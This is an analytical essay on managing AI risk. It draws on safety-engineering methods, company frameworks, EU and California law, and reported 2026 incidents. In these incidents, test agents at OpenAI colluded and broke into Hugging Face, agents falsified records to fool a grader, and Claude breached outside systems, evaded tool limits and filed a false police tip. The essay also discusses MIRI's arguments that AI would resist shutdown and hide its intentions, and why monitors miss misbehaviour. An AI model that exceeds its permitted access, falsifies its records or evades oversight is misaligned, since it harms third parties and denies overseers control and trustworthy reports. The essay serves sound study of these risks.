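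Safety engineers can set some fixed requirements without understanding the model. An inspector can verify that a computer has no network connection, or that an agent's account has no permission to erase backups. These guarantees concern the model's surroundings and resemble the Navy's requirement for a watertight hull. They hold only while people leave the barriers in place, but companies have strong commercial reasons to connect their agents to more systems.

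### Have AI companies borrowed only the vocabulary?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, argued in a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits that AI developers use the language of her field without its methods. She objected to equating safety with alignment. Safety engineers ask whether a system could hurt people in a particular use. A system might do exactly what its developers intended and still be unsafe, as the Mars lander's software was for its spacecraft. Khlaaf proposed that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and assess its risks there, as makers of self-driving cars do. Mylius notes that she also recommended STPA for studying how the parts of an AI system interact.

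There is good evidence for her complaint. Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. Leading companies were also already using the term "defence in depth", although Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to whether layers of AI safety techniques fail independently. The value of defence in depth depends almost entirely on that independence. A nuclear operator claiming to have several independent safety systems would have to show its regulator that a single fire could not disable them all.

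The way technology companies work is part of the explanation. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The researchers showed them STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

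Most of those interviewed welcomed the structure, since their own practices were improvised, but they doubted that their companies would adopt it. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and risk reviews slowed launches. Often nobody knew who was responsible for a component, or the people who found a problem had no power to get it fixed. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people who had not tried the methods on a real product, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. But the obstacles they described were management problems that a company could remove without any advance in computer science.

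The scoring method also shows why copying a procedure is not enough. A failure with a severity of 9, a likelihood of 2 and a detection score of 8 gets 144 points. So does one that scores 4, 6 and 6, even though the first might kill people and the second might only annoy customers. Experienced engineers therefore look at severity separately, but a company that has copied only the scoring might treat the two failures as equally urgent.

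AI developers can reply that the methods need a specification, which their products lack. The maker of a car's brakes can specify how quickly they must stop a car of a certain weight. No comparable specification exists for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything. Several people interviewed by Rismani and colleagues asked how either method could work for a language model with no defined use.

The reply is convincing for a general-purpose model but much less convincing for a product that uses one. A hospital can specify which files a booking agent may read, whom it may write to and how quickly staff must be able to stop it. The hospital can then draw a fault tree, apply STPA and write a safety case for that use, as Khlaaf proposes. An AI company can do the same for the coding agents it uses internally, where it controls the permissions and employs the reviewers.

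However, writing a specification does not make a model follow it. A car's brakes can do only what their designers built them to do, but the model inside a booking agent may also be able to write software, persuade a receptionist or look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. The hospital's engineers can put barriers around those abilities, but to estimate how often the barriers would fail, they would have to know what the model can do and whether it would try to get past them.

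## How have AI companies managed the risk so far?

The largest AI developers manage the risk of losing control of AI mainly through policies they wrote themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. Each one describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. In 2026, AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at how these companies control risk internally.

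### What a framework contains

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. Staff test each new model, and if it reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it and, in some cases, before developing it further. The company might filter out dangerous requests, or improve its security so that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

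The frameworks cover all five steps of risk management to some extent, but often replace a step with something easier:

| Step | What most frameworks contain | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | A short list of capabilities, usually in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI research | A systematic search for other dangers, including foreseeable misuse |
| Assess them | Tests of what the model can do | Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be |
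| Decide which are acceptable | Capability thresholds | A stated limit on risk |
| Reduce the rest | Safeguards for models that reach a threshold | A link between each safeguard and the accident it should prevent |
| Assign responsibility | A safety committee and oversight by the board | Clear rules on who can stop work that is under way |

Ziosi and colleagues attribute several of these gaps to companies using capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Capability thresholds are not based on comparable figures. If two companies have models that are equally good at helping someone make a pathogen, both models reach the same threshold. But if one company offers its model only to 200 vetted laboratories and the other sells access to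 anyone, the second creates far more risk. The tests measure part of the hazard, but not exposure or vulnerability.

Many companies also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline might be what people can already find online, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each new model adds only 10% to the risk from the one before, the risk reaches 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe.

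Capability tests are a particularly poor guide to loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic therefore writes separate risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report. An update in April 2026 described ways a model might cause serious harm and explained why Anthropic thought each was unlikely. It also said that Anthropic's strongest model did not seem to have dangerous long-term goals but had sometimes been willing to misbehave to complete a task.

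These reports resemble safety cases, and they let outsiders criticise the reasoning. Nobody can check "very low" against a limit, however.

Independent ratings of the frameworks have been low, although those that gave percentages are now out of date. In July 2025 SaferAI, the French non-profit where Malcolm Murray works, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% for risk management, and no company scored above 35%.

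Companies have since rewritten their frameworks, sometimes making them less strict. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that if one developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, whereas a bank cannot reduce its capital because a rival has done so.

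### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

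Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice, which is closer to ordinary risk management than most of the companies' own frameworks. Each company that signs the code proposes its own level of acceptable risk, but it has to define that level in advance, explain how it will tell whether a model exceeds it, and name who is responsible for managing the risk. It also has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

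California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict it is. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one might evade the company's oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

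Neither law clearly covers the 2026 incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The Commission may disagree, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

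The US government has relied on a nominally voluntary system. An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June officials ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the company responded by withdrawing both models from every customer. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get past one model's safeguards. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October, a Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

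The June order showed that someone outside a company can take a model off the market in a day, but it did not establish what a company has to do to avoid such an order or get one lifted. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the shutdown partly to personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Unless a standard is published, AI companies cannot design models to meet it, as manufacturers do with aircraft.

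### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their ability to attack software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about five days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

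OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. The company's two accounts, the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
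| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were communicating and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
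| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |

OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July, and almost eight weeks after the first warning signs. By then, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

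The people who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not, so they treated the crash as an ordinary security problem and let testing resume once they had closed the gaps they knew of. Knight Capital's staff similarly failed to act on emailed warnings. In both cases the company had the information, but it did not reach anyone who understood it and could act on it. This was a failure at the fifth step, assigning responsibility, and the company could have prevented it without any advance in AI research.

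The fourth step failed too. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. But it also didn't run its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitors need not make a model less capable, so OpenAI could have used them without spoiling the measurement. In later experiments, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get.

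OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would handle a new kind of incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learned from this one. The company expects that future incidents may look different.

Monitors and investigators also need accurate records. METR reported that agents had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. It found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications were aimed at an automated grader, not at the companies using the agents. Even so, a company that relies on such records is in a similar position to Barings, which let Nick Leeson run the office that recorded his own trades.

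### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all work on the model most responsible for the attack on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has since put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network protection and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing.

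The most important change for risk management is a new rule for when to pause work. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. In June, staff carried on unless they had a reason to stop. The company is also writing down who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

Thirty minutes is quick for people, but the agents averaged nearly 300 messages in that time. After a monitor detects a problem, OpenAI's target allows up to another 30 minutes to notify staff. The company is working on automatic shutdown for severe cases and for times when nobody responds. It would then have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because each one interrupts expensive research.

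Outsiders cannot yet tell how well these changes work. METR's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. They examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, but not how its managers responded or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said that no important removals went undisclosed. METR also acknowledged that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. Air accident investigators do not face this problem, because airlines cannot refuse them entry.

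METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether a developer's remedies address those causes. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review. Below that committee, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations to the company's leaders but, unlike the strongest bank risk departments, does not have the final say.

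### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found three, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the company stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. It could have found the first one about three months earlier if it had been looking.

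The tests had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, and the models treated the real computers as part of the exercise. The misunderstanding was an ordinary one between a customer and a supplier, and an unannounced check of the connection would have revealed it. But in a later reassessment Anthropic also blamed the models, which had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It was most worried about a case in which a model went to great lengths to upload malicious code to a public software library that programmers use worldwide.

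Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If that were the true rate, a company that examined 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing one. Across a large number of runs, rare failures are likely to occur somewhere, but they are hard for people to find by reading samples. Anthropic now uses an automated system that watches for attempts to escape a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

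Anthropic also paused some of its training and moved staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work. Such a condition is harder to abandon under pressure than a general promise to improve, as long as the teams waiting to return don't judge for themselves whether they have met it.

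### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data behind a fee or an access code, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

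The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in early October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

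According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's list of prohibited actions for the model included logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Whoever wrote the list had not foreseen that a form could mislead a murder investigation. Any list of risks leaves out what its writer did not foresee, and this weakness is worse for an agent that chooses its own tasks on randomly chosen websites. Anthropic could have avoided the problem without a better list by running the exercise on copies of websites.

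Anthropic has now done something similar. It switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also changed its training to discourage what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The first measure limits exposure and works immediately, whatever the model's goals. The second is meant to reduce the hazard itself, and the company will have to run more tests to find out whether it has worked.

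Both companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, many of which outsiders could not have discovered. But the published record still gives a poor idea of how common such incidents are. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI announced one, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face reported an attack. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for any.

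### Can anyone say stop?

A company has an obvious reason to pause after an incident, but stopping is harder when nothing has gone wrong yet and competitors are still working. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

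In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had already objected.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than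 a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case so far of a leading developer postponing a major project as a precaution. It shows that a chief executive can halt such a project, but not that anyone else at the company could have done so against the chief executive's wishes. The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic much with investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although other news may have contributed.

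The six-week delay may also do little to reduce the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and other companies are not waiting. The estimate depends on the group's model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody can verify yet, but even a figure ten times larger would be under a month. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a specific weakness, such as poor protection of its model weights, because that would help even if no other company slows down.

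Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to examine the model first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might reach a critical level of capability in only six more generations. The promise would then add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposal.

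The deeper disagreement is about how much time people need to reduce the risk. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, since it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States does not have a lead that long over China, so Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. A risk manager cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how long the remaining technical research will take.

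### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

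The limits need a common unit of measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. At one in four, the perplexity is 4, so a lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is practical because anyone with access to the model can calculate it from a fixed set of texts, and it changes fairly smoothly as models grow.

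Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make the model better at carrying out tasks, which would make it more dangerous while keeping its perplexity score within the limit.

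This is another example of Goodhart's law, and the summer's events make the last objection more serious. OpenAI reported that agents tried to cheat and communicated with each other without authorisation increasingly often during a reinforcement learning run. That run contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage the same kind of training. Regulators could combine several measures, as bank regulators do with capital and cash reserves, but they would still have to work out which ones track danger.

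Neither company has given an outsider the power to enforce its promises, so the value of those promises depends partly on whether staff can object and be heard. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to a Digital Market Reports article that month, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when necessary. Both statements could be true, since a company can pause a training run after a disaster and still discourage the people who might have prevented it.

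*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include placing evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have learned of the message board and asked why the test was still running, but would have needed legal authority to stop the test if the answer was unconvincing.

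## What can only computer science supply?

An evaluator with legal authority to stop a test still has to know when to stop it. Risk controls work only if somebody can measure the hazard, notice a failure and intervene in time. Bankers and reactor operators usually have instruments for this, though they sometimes ignore them. Critics of the risk-management view argue that nobody has reliable instruments for advanced AI, and that a company cannot get them by reorganising its staff.

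### Measuring, noticing and intervening

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the control of superintelligent AI for two decades, says in *The Problem* (2024) that developers can score what a model does but have no method for giving it a particular inner goal or verifying that the goal is there. They also cannot look for a faulty part, because the same ability to plan around obstacles makes a system both useful and dangerous. *The Problem* adds that rejecting models whose reasoning looks dangerous may only hide such reasoning, which would make developers' measurements worse.

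Noticing a failure depends on what people can see. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December the institute's researchers reported that oversight is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that people can catch it doing something undesirable. In their tests of new models, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

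This can mislead a risk manager who relies on records. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions in three months and its monitor catches 95. The company then switches to a new model, which also attempts 100, but the monitor catches only 60 of them. Staff see alarms fall by more than a third and may conclude that the new model is safer, even though missed actions have risen from 5 to 40. The company could test the monitor by planting harmful actions, much as airport inspectors carry fake weapons through security. That would show how well the monitor catches tricks the staff thought of, but not how well it catches tricks a capable model might invent.

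Anyone running a language model today can stop it by pressing a button, as a researcher pointed out in a reply to *The Problem*. MIRI is concerned about later systems that pursue long-term goals competently. Such a system would have a reason to resist both shutdown and retraining, since a new goal would usually interfere with its current one. Developers normally correct a faulty model by retraining it, so they could lose control of the system and their main way of fixing it.

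These problems also affect the financial methods that depend on evidence. A court cannot assign liability, and an insurer cannot set a premium, if nobody can reconstruct what a system did. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

### The one-attempt argument

MIRI's scientists believe that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its research leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. They base this figure on an argument about why the usual way of making technology safe would fail.

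The argument starts with the gap between what developers reward in training and what a model learns to pursue. *The Problem* compares this to evolution, which favoured people who ate well and so gave humans a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food. The goals a model learns instead of the intended ones might likewise look harmless until it could pursue them in new ways.

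Developers could not rely on testing to discover this, because a system that wanted power and understood its position would behave well until it had a real chance of getting it. *The Problem* observes that watching someone play a board game cannot show whether they would abuse power. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such testing to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

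People can therefore safely experiment only on systems that cannot take over. At some point developers would have to apply what they learned to a system that can, which MIRI calls the "first critical try". If that try failed, nobody would be left to learn from it the way investigators learn from an air crash.

Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems provide some lessons but doubts that the lessons will be good enough. People often mistake his position for the claim that earlier experiments are useless. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing beforehand, which Yudkowsky says he does not believe either.

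### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare superintelligence with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. They call the features that make such projects hard "curses", as Adler explains in a review of the book.

Engineers cannot physically repair a space probe after launch. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, which let engineers fix some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism helps only while it still works. Developers who plan to retrain a misbehaving AI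 system likewise depend on being able to retrain it after it misbehaves.

He also describes Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. Engineers had tested the parts on Earth and knew the relevant physics, but no test had reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

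Nuclear reactors show how quickly a system can go out of control and how narrow the margin for error can be. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. More than 99% of the neutrons appear almost instantly, but about 0.65% appear seconds or minutes later. As long as the chain reaction needs those late neutrons to keep going, power changes slowly enough for operators to control it. If the reaction can grow without them, which takes a change of less than one percentage point, power can double many times in a second. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. The reactor exploded within seconds. If an AI system helped build its own successors, progress might also accelerate faster than its developers could respond.

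Computer security must also deal with opponents who look for unusual cases. In 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread across the internet by itself, sent 536 characters to a program that had set aside space for 512. The extra characters overwrote part of memory and let the worm take over. Ordinary users had no reason to send such a message, so years of normal use had not revealed the flaw. If one input in a trillion defeats a safeguard, random testing will almost never find it, but an intelligent attacker may find it on the first attempt.

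All three comparisons come from engineering, as many of the risk professionals' examples do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that safety engineers know how complex systems fail. They think anyone who applied an engineer's standards to superintelligence would refuse to build it.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents but never the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Viking 1 itself supports this objection. It landed on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars and operated for six years, although NASA had planned for 90 days. First attempts can succeed, at least when engineers understand what they are building.

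Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for why NASA's missions came as close to working as they did. He thinks AI developers are closer to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes but could not explain why they worked. Barak thinks this understates how well developers can already shape their products, since hundreds of millions of people would not use them otherwise. Which of them is right depends on how much researchers understand about the inside of a model and how much they need to understand, and the comparisons don't establish either.

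### The option not to build

Risk managers can recommend avoiding a risk altogether instead of accepting every project and adding controls. A bank does this when it refuses to sell a product that it cannot value. The one-attempt argument is a serious objection to plans that rely on recovering from accidents, but it is also a reason for a manager who can reject a project to do so.

Yudkowsky considers knowing when to refuse a job the first skill of a good engineer. A nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor with plain water as its only means of absorbing neutrons, because the water boils away as the reactor heats up. An aerospace engineer would refuse to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because following careful procedures isn't enough without knowing how such a virus could work. MIRI wants no one to build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that people can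 do so without destroying themselves.

Choosing to avoid the risk still requires technical judgement. A government would have to know which systems to forbid, and a company that planned to stop at the last safe model would have to recognise it before building the next one. The Asterisk review *More Was Possible* says that the book's strict proposals for monitoring computer chips rest on specific beliefs about AI. One is that the danger will come from a single superintelligent system that other systems cannot monitor or counter. Another is that the system could improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware it had would hardly matter. The reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend these beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, a less drastic policy might be enough.

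A halt would also leave the original problem unsolved. MIRI's condition for ending a halt is a scientific consensus, which only research could produce. Risk managers could recommend a halt and governments could enforce it, but computer scientists would have to find out whether it could ever end safely.

### Learning from small failures

Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because they draw a sharp line between today's AI and superintelligence. He expects different skills to pass human level at different times, so there would be no single moment when everything changed. People would have increasingly capable AI to help with defence and research. Developers would also see failures grow more serious long before a system could kill everyone. He accepts that developers might explain these failures away, but thinks they would then have missed many chances to respond.

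Barak points out that people would get no warning only if model after model hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other work. He considers this possible but very unlikely.

Some researchers at AI companies take a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models". It also reports that fewer people now think alignment will have to work the first time.

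Yudkowsky replies that gradual change does not remove the final step. In the discussion of *The Problem*, he imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The citizens can study the dragon while it is small. Even if it takes ten years to grow instead of a day, they must finally trust that what they learned from the small dragon applies to the large one.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that a change in conditions does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that becoming able to take over changes something the safeguards depend on. Shlegeris agrees that the danger is real if the AI is already working against people, because whether people notice a problem would then depend on whether the AI could take over.

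Yudkowsky answered with a rough count. Suppose 24 relevant things change between systems that people can safely study and systems that could kill them. If 12 give early signs and researchers foresee another six, six surprises remain. If each surprise had an independent 10% chance of being fatal (a figure chosen here only for illustration), the total risk would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, even though researchers had warning of or foresaw three quarters of the changes. With a 1% chance for each surprise, the total would be about 6%, so the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

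A participant in the discussion of Barak's review described the gap more precisely by comparing X, the level of capability at which a system can reliably hide harmful intentions, with Y, the level at which it could take over. If Y is lower than X, people will probably see clumsy takeover attempts before a skilful one, although even a clumsy attempt could do great harm. If Y is much higher than X, researchers can catch and study only systems below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide their intentions badly.

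The events of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Barak expected visible failures before catastrophic ones, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents produced several. But people learn from small failures only if they notice them, and Taylor and colleagues found that the conditions for noticing them are getting worse. Developers also have to fix what they find. A critic of Barak's position proposed that, before building more capable models, companies should show that existing ones almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a user's code or fail a safety test they are able to pass. No company has met that standard.

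### What kind of failure were the 2026 incidents?

Alignment researchers mostly blame the agents' willingness to attack and expect such incidents to become more common and more harmful as agents get more capable. Security practitioners mostly blame neglected precautions and do not think the agents' hacking showed a new level of ability.

The same event can be both a risk-management problem and a computer science problem. The attack on Hugging Face required agents that would attack and a test environment that let them reach the internet, so either better alignment or better isolation could have prevented it. The practical disagreement is over which remedy will keep working as models improve.

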